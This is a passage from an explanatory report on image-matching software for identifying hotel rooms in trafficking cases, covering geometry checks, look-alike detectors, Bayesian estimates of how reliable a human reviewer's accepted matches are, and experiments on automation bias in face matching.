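Stylianou and colleagues hoped the displays would help investigators decide whether to trust a result, but neither of their papers reports a test with users. They cite a 2019 study of trafficking investigators in which Deeb-Swihart, Endert and Bruckman advised designers to use algorithms that people can interpret and displays that give officers an intuition for how the process works, though an officer with that intuition can still accept a wrong hotel.

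The linen and carpet example suggests that a display can help, since it reveals a mistake that can't be seen from the score. But a heat map will also highlight something in any high-scoring pair, whether or not the match is correct. In another example from Stylianou and colleagues, the map highlighted headboard lights that really were similar, but the two rooms were in different hotels. A reviewer who looked at the highlighted areas would have seen good support for a wrong match, and automation bias would also have pushed them toward accepting it.

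Heat maps for newer networks have the same problem. *Plug to Place* reports that Black and colleagues adapted the method to transformers, a newer network design, and found that the network concentrated on bed covers, bed runners and tiled shower walls. These are sensible places to look, but hotel chains often standardise them.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give analysts both right and wrong candidates, with and without the display. In an invented example, analysts accept 60% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones without the display, and 75% of right candidates with it. If they also accept 35% of wrong candidates with the display, it has mostly made them more willing to say yes, but if they accept only 10%, it has helped them tell the difference. Researchers could not distinguish these two outcomes without including wrong candidates in the study. Asking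 analysts whether the display was useful would not settle the question either, since a persuasive display probably feels useful.

### Checking the geometry

Another way to check a candidate is to see whether the two pictures line up. Zaffar, Nan and Kooij (2024) tested this on outdoor photographs in *On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition*, as a second check on matches proposed by a faster search. The software pairs up small distinctive points, as in the landmark methods described earlier, and then runs a procedure called RANSAC. RANSAC picks a few pairs at random, works out the change of viewpoint they imply, and counts how many of the other pairs fit. It repeats this many times and keeps the highest count. The pairs that fit are called inliers, and a large number of them indicates a reliable match.

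RANSAC copes well with random errors. Suppose that only a fifth of the pairs are correct and each draw uses four. The chance that all four are correct is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Over 1,000 draws, the number that Zaffar and colleagues allowed for one version, the chance of at least one fully correct draw is

$$1-(1-0.0016)^{1000} \approx 0.80.$$

Repeated furniture produces systematic errors. If a chain buys the same headboard for two hundred hotels, the points on one headboard line up with the points on any other. The software finds many inliers and correctly matches the headboards, but the hotel can still be wrong. Zaffar and colleagues note that repetitive structures, trees and walls also cause false matches outdoors.

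Repetition within a single picture has the opposite effect. One version avoids ambiguous pairs by accepting a point's best partner only if its distance is less than 0.6 times that of the second best. When a room has two identical bedside lamps, a point on one lamp may have partners at distances of 0.30 and 0.32. The ratio is 0.94, so the software drops the pair, and the lamps don't count toward the match even when the hotel is correct.

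This method could still help analysts if the software drew the inliers on the pictures. Fifty inliers on a printed headboard are weak evidence, but a dozen along the grain of a wooden door or a crack in a tile would be much stronger, because no factory reproduces those patterns.

### Comparing objects within rooms

AirRoom, a system that Yao and colleagues built to recognise rooms, combines a search over whole pictures with checks on objects and geometry. It first picks the five most similar rooms. It then separates out the furniture and compares each object, and each group of neighbouring objects, with those in the five candidates. It counts a pair of objects only if each is the other's closest match. Finally, it takes the two rooms with the best combined scores and chooses the one with more matching points.

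On four sets of simulated rooms, AirRoom chose correctly for 87% to 94% of queries. Most of that accuracy came from a strong first search. AnyLoc, an existing method for recognising places, scored 86% to 92% on the same rooms and beat AirRoom on one of the four sets. AirRoom's later stages helped more when the first search was weak. With the general-purpose network DINOv2 as the first stage, they raised accuracy on one set from 54% to 71%, and the final point-matching stage contributed about five of those 17 percentage points.

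These figures are a poor guide to performance on hotels. The largest sets had only 105 rooms, while a hotel may have two hundred with the same furniture. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that their pictures include no rooms with rearranged furniture, which is what an analyst normally sees when comparing two rooms in one hotel. And if the right room is not among the first five, the later stages cannot recover it.

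### Detecting look-alikes

Geometry checks fail on look-alikes partly because of how engineers design and train the matching software. Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) note in *Doppelgangers++* that the software is designed to find as many corresponding points as possible and generally cannot use evidence against a match. Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2026) add in *FlexGlue* that engineers train these matchers only on overlapping pictures, so the matchers never learn to reject a pair.

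*Doppelgangers* (2023) treated the problem as a yes-or-no question and trained a classifier on labelled pairs of landmark photographs to decide whether two similar pictures show the same physical surface. Its standard example is the Arc de Triomphe, whose two sides look nearly identical apart from their sculptures. Xiangli and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that uses features from a network for three-dimensional reconstruction.

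Lindenberger and colleagues then built the first test of this kind to include indoor pairs. They took pictures at three large sites and used an image search to find pairs that looked alike but did not overlap. In one pair, the cameras were on different floors, 0.4 metres apart horizontally and 7.6 metres apart vertically. Each site supplied 500 of these non-overlapping pairs and 500 pairs that did overlap. The table gives the AUC, which is again 50% for guessing.

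| Detector | Landmarks | Sites with indoor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgangers | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Doppelgangers++ | 98.1% | 78.6% |
| Doppelgangers++, with street scenes added to its training | 98.1% | 73.3% |
| FlexGlue | 98.4% | 88.8% |

Every detector did worse on the sites with indoor pairs, and extra training on street images made one of them even worse there. None of the detectors' training data included labelled indoor look-alikes. When Lindenberger and colleagues added some to FlexGlue's training data, its AUC rose to 92.3%.

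An investigator would care more about how a detector performs at a strict setting than about its average performance. Xiangli and colleagues measured what share of true pairs a detector accepts when 99% of the pairs it accepts must be true. On unfamiliar street scenes, the 2023 classifier accepted 0.3% of the true pairs. Doppelgangers++ accepted 31%, or 74% after training on more varied scenes. Even a good detector therefore rejects many correct matches when it is set to avoid false ones.

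Developers are now working partly on speed. *XDG* (2026) describes a detector that is competitive with the best and more than three times as fast. Xiao (2026), in *MVDG*, argues that comparing two pictures at a time wastes evidence when more are available. This argument also applies to hotels, since a case file may include several photographs of one room and a candidate hotel usually has many.

These detectors decide whether two pictures show the same surface, but in a hotel search the analyst wants to know whether they show the same hotel. If the query shows room 405 and the database has only room 425, a perfect detector would correctly answer "different" and the analyst would lose the right hotel. A "different" result would therefore usually be very weak evidence against a hotel. A "same" result from a reliable detector would be strong evidence for it, because it would mean that someone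 had photographed that very room.

### Estimating doubt from the candidate list

Robots and driverless cars also recognise places from photographs. A confident mistake can corrupt a robot's map, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate when the top match is wrong. They often judge these methods by sorting all queries from least to most doubtful and accepting matches in that order. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct matches accepted so far. AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall. It equals 1 if every correct match comes before every wrong one.

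Zaffar and colleagues compared several methods on six sets of outdoor photographs.

| Basis for the estimate | Average AUC-PR | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to predict doubt (STUN) | 0.54 | 0.1 ms |
| Distance between the two embeddings | 0.69 | 0.05 ms |
| Spread of the top candidates on a map | 0.77 | 1 ms |
| Geometry, with SIFT points | 0.76 | 129 ms |
| Geometry, with SuperPoint points | 0.87 | 848 ms |
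| Geometry, with DELF points | 0.93 | 1,587 ms |

Zaffar and colleagues consider the geometric methods too slow for many real-time uses. The delay hardly matters to an analyst, because checking 100 candidates at 1.6 seconds each takes under three minutes. A bigger concern is that the methods probably work less well indoors than these figures suggest, because hotel corridors contain more identical, mass-produced objects than streets do.

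Zaffar and colleagues' map-based method takes the ten best candidates and measures how far apart they are, giving more weight to the closest matches. If the ten are scattered across the country, the picture probably shows something common. The method would have flagged a search like the Ohio one, where the results shared a chain's fittings, if the branches were in different cities. It fails when the database holds far more pictures of some places than of others. Zaffar and colleagues give the example of two places that look the same, one with 1,000 stored pictures and the other with one. Nearly all the top candidates then come from the first place, so the method rates the match as reliable even when the query shows the second. A tourist hotel with hundreds of traveller photographs could similarly fill the list when the query shows a roadside motel that looks like it. An area filter causes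 a similar problem, because it forces all the candidates close together whether or not the right hotel is among them.

Miller, Milford and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Doubt*, use only the similarity scores. With the top ten scores in order from *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, their combined measure is

$$\text{doubt} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=2}^{10}\frac{s_i}{s_1} + \frac{s_{\text{median}}}{s_1}\right).$$

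If the first candidate scores 0.96 and the other nine score 0.48, the doubt is 0.5. If the other nine score 0.95, as they might when many branches of a chain have the same room design, the doubt is 0.99. The measure needs no training and takes less than 0.03 milliseconds. Its AUC-PR averaged 0.92 across nine search methods and six sets of outdoor pictures. This is not directly comparable with the 0.93 for DELF geometry because the two studies used different search methods and partly different pictures.

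This measure would be easy to add to a hotel search, but the software should count each hotel only once. Otherwise, ten good pictures of the right hotel would score close together and be treated as a sign of doubt. The measure can still be badly wrong when the right hotel is missing from the database. If the database has one look-alike and nothing else similar, the look-alike scores well above the rest and the measured doubt is low.

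### Sockets and brand names

Electrical sockets can provide a clue that doesn't depend on how similar two rooms look. The detector in *Plug to Place* finds possible sockets, classifies their type, and looks up the countries that use that type. The first stage often picked out other objects, such as switchboards, and the second stage rejected 1,393 of the 3,759 possible sockets for this reason.

The 96% accuracy mentioned earlier is also less informative than it sounds, because a result counts as correct if the socket type fits the country. The paper lists 65 countries for type C and 46 for type A, so a fit may exclude few candidates. A conflict can be more useful, but 45 of the 1,212 most confident results, about one in 27, conflicted with the hotel's true country. An analyst should therefore enlarge and inspect the socket before rejecting a hotel. The researchers leave human inspection to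 future work, but this check is relatively easy for a person, who needs only a clear picture and a chart of socket types.

The AI agent in *Neos* read "BONVOY" on a television and named the Residence Inn in Marina del Rey. The benchmark's reference answer is only "Residence Inn", so the scoring confirms the hotel chain but not the branch. The larger version of Neos correctly answered 53% of the full set of questions that includes this example.

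The agent's written instructions sensibly require it to treat captions and page titles as leads, not as proof of what a picture shows, and to verify decisive facts. But they also require it to return a short, exact answer with no explanation, and to give its best-supported answer if it runs out of steps. That is fine for a quiz, but an investigator would receive the name of one hotel, with no mention of the other branches that fit the same clues. The log of the agent's searches would be more useful to an investigator than its answer.

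### The report that leaves the search tool

Once an analyst has chosen a likely hotel, TraffickCam can produce a report for police or others who may know nothing about image search. Stylianou and colleagues want the report to be "self-contained and convincing". They say it contains the query with the victim masked, the search criteria, the analyst's notes and the selected results. The analyst can add, remove and reorder those results to argue for a conclusion or show how certain it is.

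Allowing analysts to edit the report can make their reasoning easier to follow. The software ranks hotels by similarity score, and a hotel can score highly because a carpet resembles bed linen. If the right hotel ranked 37th and the analyst recognized it by a distinctive lamp, a report that opens with 36 wrong hotels would confuse a detective. The analyst can avoid this by moving the best comparison to the top and explaining it in the notes.

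However, a sceptical reader most needs to see the candidates that an analyst is most likely to remove. Suppose that the first 36 results include 20 branches of the same chain with the same lamp. If the analyst removes them, the report shows two matching lamps and looks conclusive, even though the lamp identifies only the chain. A detective who sees only the edited version cannot tell whether the lamp is specific to one branch or common across the chain, and neither can a defence lawyer later on.

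Stylianou and colleagues do not list the original ranking among the report's contents. The software could easily include it by printing each result's original position and score beside it, showing how many results the analyst removed, and attaching the unedited list as an appendix. This would keep the first page clear and let a second reviewer start from the list that the software returned. The unedited list also matters for any duty to keep records of the search.

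## A calculation of what a human check adds

Top-K accuracy limits how many hotels an analyst can find. The police also need to know how often the matches an analyst accepts are correct, and a short calculation shows what that depends on.

Let *r* be the chance that the right hotel is on the candidate list, *h* the chance that the reviewer accepts it when it is there, and *f* the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong hotel when it is not. A search ends in a correct acceptance with probability *rh*, and in a wrong acceptance from a list without the right hotel with probability (1 − *r*)*f*. The share of accepted matches that are correct is therefore

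$$P = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}.$$

Doctors use the same formula to calculate how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has the disease. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies it to surveillance systems that flag suspects.

The hotel studies described so far did not measure *h* or *f*, so this calculation assumes *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. It uses *r* = 0.299, the top-100 accuracy that Stylianou and colleagues measured on Hotels-50K with medium silhouettes. Out of 1,000 queries, 299 produce lists that contain the right hotel, and the reviewer accepts it from 239 of those lists. The other 701 lists do not contain it, and the reviewer accepts a wrong hotel from 140 of them. So 63% of the 379 accepted matches are correct.

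Without a reviewer, the police could only go to the hotel at the top of each list. They would find the right hotel for 59 of the 1,000 queries and go to a wrong one for the other 941. On these assumptions, the reviewer finds four times as many right hotels and prevents about 85% of the wrong visits.

The formula ignores cases where the reviewer picks a wrong hotel from a list that also contains the right one. In the example, the reviewer fails to accept the right hotel on 60 such lists. If the reviewer picked a wrong hotel from all 60, the share correct would be 54%, so the true figure is between 54% and 63%.

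It is often easier to work with odds, the number of right acceptances for each wrong one:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{h}{f}.$$

The odds that the right hotel is on the list are 0.299/0.701, or 0.43. A reviewer's acceptance multiplies these odds by *h*/*f* = 4, which raises them to 1.7, a probability of 63%. If the reviewer accepts right and wrong hotels equally often, *h*/*f* is 1 and the odds don't change.

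Pollanen warns against treating a large *h*/*f* as the probability of being right, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. A reviewer who is four times as likely to accept a right hotel as a wrong one will be correct in four out of five acceptances only if half of the lists contain the right hotel.

### How many candidates the reviewer looks at

An *f* of 0.2 on a list of 100 requires great accuracy in each comparison. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, give the chance of at least one false match in *n* independent comparisons as 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance of a false match in a single comparison. For *f* to be 0.2 over 100 comparisons, *e* has to be about 0.0022, or one false match in about 450 comparisons. With an *e* of 0.007, which they take from a study of firearms examiners, *f* would be about 0.5,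 and only about 40% of accepted hotel matches would be correct.

Shorter lists seem to make accepted matches more reliable, but the reviewer finds fewer of the right hotels. On the same Hotels-50K queries, the right hotel is in the first ten results 14.1% of the time. If the reviewer is equally likely to mistake any wrong candidate for the right hotel, checking only ten candidates cuts *f* to 2.2%, and 86% of accepted matches are correct. The reviewer would find only 113 right hotels per 1,000 queries, down from 239.

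But a reviewer is more likely to accept a wrong candidate that closely resembles the right one, and the software ranks the closest look-alikes first. In the worst case, every hotel the reviewer would mistake for the right one is already in the first ten. Then *f* stays at 0.2, and only 40% of accepted matches are correct. A short list could therefore make accepted matches much more or much less reliable, depending on where the look-alikes rank.

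Vanderplas and colleagues want forensic reports to state how many items the software searched, how many results it returned and how many of those a person compared. Without these numbers, nobody can estimate the error rate for the whole search.

### A second reviewer

Suppose that a match counts only if two reviewers accept it, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to make the same mistake. The chance that both accept a right hotel is 0.8² = 0.64, and the chance that both accept a wrong one is 0.2² = 0.04. Out of 1,000 queries, both reviewers accept 191 right hotels and 28 wrong ones, so 87% of accepted matches are correct. However, the second reviewer rejects 48 right hotels that the first accepted.

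Two reviewers' errors on hotel rooms are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that a quarter of the query images show a chain's standard room, and that for those rooms each reviewer accepts a wrong hotel from 80% of the lists that lack the right one. The other rooms are so distinctive that neither reviewer accepts a wrong hotel for them. The average *f* is still 0.2, and one reviewer working alone is still correct 63% of the time. But the two reviewers now agree on 112 wrong hotels, up from 28, and on the same 191 right ones. The share correct is again 63%, so adding the second reviewer loses 48 right hotels without improving that share. This happens even if the two never speak, because they make their mistakes on the same rooms.

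Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured how often two examiners make the same mistake. The 72 examiners they studied, who had formal forensic training, wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. When one examiner made this mistake, another made it on the same pair about 19% of the time.

Ulery and colleagues estimated from this that blind verification, a second check by someone who does not know the first conclusion, would leave 1.7% of matching pairs wrongly ruled out. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.8%. Checking one's own work was less effective. When examiners saw the matches they had missed again about seven months later, they repeated 30% of those errors. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025), a study of 156 examiners, found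 a similar pattern. The examiners wrongly ruled out 4.2% of matching pairs, and other examiners reproduced 15% of those errors.

The *f* in the formula concerns false matches, and no two examiners made the same one in either study. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because false matches were so rare. In the research by Ulery and colleagues, the 169 examiners made six, and other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times without repeating the mistake. The usual rate of false matches was 0.1%. Even if the rate for these six pairs were ten times as high, there would be nearly a one in four chance of seeing no repeats. Several people's decisions about one pair also depend on each other, as *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) points out, so 143 comparisons of six pairs provide less information than 143 comparisons of different pairs.

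Shared errors are probably more common with rooms, because two branches of a chain can have rooms that look identical, even to a second reviewer.

### When the hotel is missing

Every query in Hotels-50K comes from a hotel in the database. If half of those hotels were missing, *r* would fall to about 0.15. With *h* and *f* unchanged, the reviewer would accept 120 right hotels and 170 wrong ones, so only 41% of accepted matches would be correct. At these values of *h* and *f*, most accepted matches are wrong whenever *r* is below 0.2.

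The table repeats the calculation for one reviewer with the top-100 figures that Kamath and colleagues reported for Hotel-ID.

| Source of *r* | *r* | Share correct | Share correct if half the hotels are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels-50K, medium silhouettes | 29.9% | 63% | 41% |
| Hotel-ID, batch-all | 46.5% | 78% | 55% |
| Hotel-ID, selectively contrastive | 59.7% | 86% | 63% |
| Hotel-ID, classifier | 84.8% | 96% | 75% |

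The reviewer is equally good in every row, so the rise from 63% to 96% comes entirely from the software and the easier benchmark, which has only 7,770 hotels. An agency would therefore be wrong to report the 96% as evidence of its analysts' skill.

The figure of one half is invented, and coverage of hotels may be much better than that. TraffickCam has about 500,000 hotels, and Kamath and colleagues put the worldwide total at over half a million. But a hotel is effectively missing if all its stored photographs predate a renovation. Private lets are also effectively missing, unless the search tool covers them as Raven does.

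### Why a larger database helps and hurts

Adding places to a database can raise *r*, but it also adds look-alikes, which raises *f*. With the database that lacks half the hotels, 41% of accepted matches are correct. Doubling it to include every hotel in the queries returns *r* to 0.299. If the new hotels bring as many convincing look-alikes as the old ones, the chance that no look-alike fools the reviewer falls from 0.8 to 0.8² = 0.64, so *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The share correct would then be 49%, compared with 63% if *f* stayed at 0.2.

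Doubling the database again, this time with places where none of the query images were taken, cannot raise *r* further, but it raises *f* to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, and the share correct falls to 37%.

*The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* (2014) reports a similar rise and fall in simulated fingerprint searches. As the database grew, the chance of finding the true source levelled off while the number of close non-matches kept rising, which suggests there is a best database size.

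The 2025 fingerprint study provides contrary evidence. Its pairs came from the FBI's current database, which is larger than the one used in the earlier research and can return non-matching prints that look much more like the print being searched. The examiners made false matches on 0.2% of non-matching pairs, and the researchers found no evidence of an increase over the earlier rate. They suggest that agencies' precautions may be working. One participant made most of the false matches, so the rate is a poor estimate of a typical examiner's error rate.

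The effect of database size depends on how common chance matches are. Pollanen puts the chance that an unrelated person matches a standard DNA profile at about one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles would produce an average of 0.000001 chance matches. If forty branches of a hotel chain have the same room, the database contains 39 chance matches for any one of them, though an area filter removes most of these.

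### One piece of corroboration

Corroboration fits into the same calculation as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hotel is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the hotel is wrong. Suppose that phone records place a suspect near the accepted hotel on the night in question. Assume that this would happen for 60% of right hotels and 6% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.06 = 10, and it multiplies the odds:

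$$1.7 \times 10 = 17, \qquad P = \frac{17}{18} \approx 94\%.$$

In the original example of 1,000 queries, the phone records would support about 144 of the 239 right matches and 8 of the 140 wrong ones. Counting only the supported matches raises the share that are right from 63% to 94%, a larger increase than an independent second reviewer provides.

Evidence from outside the pictures, such as phone records, helps most where another look at the pictures is useless. For the standard chain rooms in the earlier example, *h* and *f* are both 0.8, so only 30% of accepted matches are correct however many such reviewers look. The phone records would raise that to 81%.

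If the records do not place the phone near the hotel, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.94, or 0.43, and the share of matches that are correct drops from 63% to 42%. An investigator who reports the phone records only when they support the match will therefore overstate the evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the evidence is independent of the image comparison and of how the analyst chose the candidates. If the analyst used the phone's location to set the area filter, the phone was near every hotel on the list, including the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An electrical socket, the clue studied in *Plug to Place*, is not independent either, because it comes from the same photograph.

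### Measuring the reviewer

Researchers would have to test analysts on real rooms to replace the assumed values of *h* and *f*. They could measure *f* with an existing benchmark by deleting the right hotel from the database before each search and asking analysts to review the list that the search returns. The analysts should not know which lists lack the right hotel, and they should be able to reject every hotel on a list.

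Such a test would have to be fairly large. If analysts accepted a wrong hotel from 20 of 100 lists, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would be about 13% to 29%. With *r* and *h* as before, the share correct could then be from 54% to 72%.

The value of *r* may not hold in casework either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that in four of five benchmarks for locating photographs, most test images came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference data. When they separated the test and reference photographers in one benchmark of street scenes, the accuracy of three methods at naming the country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points. Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID should avoid this flaw because they keep app users in the test and reference data separate, but their queries are still travellers' photographs, not pictures from real cases.

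Researchers should also report *h* and *f* separately for different kinds of room. In the chain-room example, the overall figure of 63% combines distinctive rooms, where every accepted match is correct, with standard rooms, where 70% of accepted matches are wrong. A detective with a photograph of a standard room needs the figure for standard rooms.

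## Experiments on people who review candidate matches

The calculation assumed that a reviewer accepts the right hotel from 80% of the lists that contain it and a wrong hotel from 20% of the lists that do not. Psychologists have measured the equivalent rates for faces, and people did much worse. Trained fingerprint examiners make very few false matches but miss many correct ones.

### Candidate lists of faces

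In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people with the software that Australia's passport office uses to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked picture with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the eight pictures and asked participants to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

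In the first experiment, 36 students each checked 300 lists. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Children's faces change faster than adults' faces, so the children were hardest to match even though the two photographs of each child were taken only about six years apart, compared with nearly ten for the adults.

In the second experiment, participants each reviewed 180 lists, with 18 seconds per list. Forty-eight students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Twenty-four passport officers, who check such lists as one part of their job, were right 48.1% of the time. Seven facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, were right 69.1% of the time. The officers had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, but longer service was not associated with higher accuracy among officers or examiners. Individual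 scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had found much the same when officers compared photographs with live people. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and neither experience nor training predicted who did well.

The examiners in the 2015 test did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. The test included only seven examiners, all from one office, which is too few to estimate their advantage precisely. Also, 18 seconds is much less time than they would spend on a real case.

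Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, summarise the 2015 results as 45% correct both on lists that included the applicant and on lists that did not. For the earlier calculation, this means *h* is 0.45 and *f* is 0.55. With those values and the same chance that the right hotel is on the list, only 26% of accepted hotel matches would be correct, compared with 63% before. Rooms may be easier or harder to match than faces, so 26% is not an estimate for hotels, but the difference shows how much the 63% depended on assumptions about the reviewer.

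People made fewer errors, about 30%, in an older test with ten faces per list. White and colleagues think part of the difference comes from the software, which can find closer look-alikes among a million faces than a researcher can in a small collection. This could also explain why their participants were slightly more accurate for non-white applicants (52%) than for white ones (48%), although most such studies find that people do worse with faces from other ethnic groups. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and probably found closer look-alikes for white applicants. Hotel software could likewise find close look-alikes among the rooms of a chain with hundreds of branches.

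Real lists may be harder in other ways. According to Carragher and Hancock, a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as lists grew longer. A hotel analyst may look through 100 candidates. Real targets can also be rare. Half of the test lists contained a match, but by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Laboratory studies of identity checks show that people are worse at detecting what they seldom see.

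### Verdicts that come before the comparison

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) gave people the machine's answer first, and made some of the answers wrong. They showed students 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. Each of the three experiments had 30 students. In one, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels, and in another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs that the students judged correctly.

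| Instruction | Faces shown | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who tried to ignore the labels still did worse when the labels were wrong. Students who had to check the labels were affected more, and when a pair was wrongly labelled "same", they caught the mistake less than half the time. This is discouraging because an instruction to "verify the result" is close to what most agencies would give a reviewer.

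In the third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels for the first two thirds of the session. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with correct labels for pairs of the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is imprecise because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so it depends on 30 judgements. The general result is still plausible, and it is a problem for any reviewer whose software is usually right.

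Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, investigated how the labels have this effect. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, and later excluded 33 people who had failed to match or distinguish well-known celebrities. Some volunteers read that a computer had already judged each pair, others read that a person had, and a third group got no verdict. For each pair, half of the volunteers with verdicts saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the verdicts carried no information about whether the faces matched.

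Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people when the verdict was "same", and 17% when it was "different". But "same" verdicts also raised the share of true matches that they accepted, from 66% to 72%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The verdict changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before saying yes, but not how well they could tell faces apart. Some people had taken Fysh and Bindemann's results to suggest that labels distract people from the faces, but in that case the volunteers should have become worse at telling faces apart.

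It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A colleague's opinion can therefore bias a reviewer as much as the software's result can.

An algorithm's verdict has more influence on reviewers when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. A hotel photograph with the victim erased also hides part of what the reviewer needs to compare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely more on automation when they are rushed.

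### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

Fysh and Bindemann's labels were wrong far more often than good face software is, and Howard and colleagues' were wrong half the time. Both teams also chose which pairs to mislabel without regard to which ones are difficult for real software. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their simulated machine on a real face-recognition network. The network judged all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so they had to invent errors. In four of their five experiments, they assigned these errors to the pairs the network had come closest to misjudging.

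Participants in Britain first judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the machine's verdict on screen. Each row of the table describes a separate group of about 50 people.

| Machine's accuracy | What participants saw or knew | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict, accuracy known | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity value, accuracy known | 76.2% | 86.6% |
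| 92.9% | Verdict, accuracy known | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Verdict, accuracy unknown | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Verdict, accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Verdict, accuracy unknown | 76.0% | 75.0% |

An accurate machine helped people, but they never did as well as the machine alone. In the first row, the machine made 2 errors in 84 pairs, and the average participant made about 14 with its help. At most 2 of those errors could have come from accepting the machine's mistakes, so the other 12 or so must have come from overruling it when it was right. Accuracy also fell on the pairs the machine got wrong, so participants showed both automation bias and too little trust in the machine.

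In the fifth experiment, one version of the machine made errors only on pairs that people usually judge with over 89% accuracy. Participants still often failed to correct it. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that a human check is not enough because the software's errors occur on hard cases that people may be unable to correct. The experiment suggests that people cannot be relied on to correct errors on easy cases either.

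Yet other studies have found that people and software together do better than either alone. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues that found this using a method called fusion. The person judges the faces without knowing the machine's score, and a formula then takes a weighted average of the two judgements. In the experiments above, the person sees the machine's verdict first and makes the final decision.

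An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the person and the machine both rate pairs from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), and that the formula gives the machine two thirds of the weight. On one pair, the machine wrongly leans towards "same" at +0.5 and the person says −2. On another, the machine is rightly confident at +2.5 and the person again says −2:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2)\approx-0.33,\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}(2.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2)=1.$$

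The average gives the right answer both times. A person who had the final say and was equally sure about both pairs would overrule the machine on both and get the second one wrong. Fusion works because the person and the machine make partly different errors, and because a formula applies the weights consistently. If the person sees the machine's result first, their judgement moves towards it, leaving less independent information to average.

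Carragher and Hancock found no reliable difference between participants who saw a similarity value with each verdict and those who saw only the verdict, although in principle the values should let people do this weighting themselves.

Hotel software is now closer to the weak machine in the table. On the medium-masked queries in Hotels-50K, its first result was right only 5.9% of the time, so an analyst adds a great deal by rejecting wrong results. With the machine that was 54.8% accurate, people's final answers were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the machine's. If hotel software becomes as accurate as face software, giving a human the final say could lower the system's accuracy.

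### Scores, case details and position in the list

Search results often show a number beside each candidate, and sometimes other information. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, assigned such details to candidates at random. They showed 149 US adults a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

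Participants rated the face with a score of 98 as more like the robber (4.21 out of 7) than the faces with scores of 90 (3.58) or 84 (3.20). But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of those who chose someone, 34.5% chose the face with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. All three scores sound high, so the result might have been different for a face with a score of 40.

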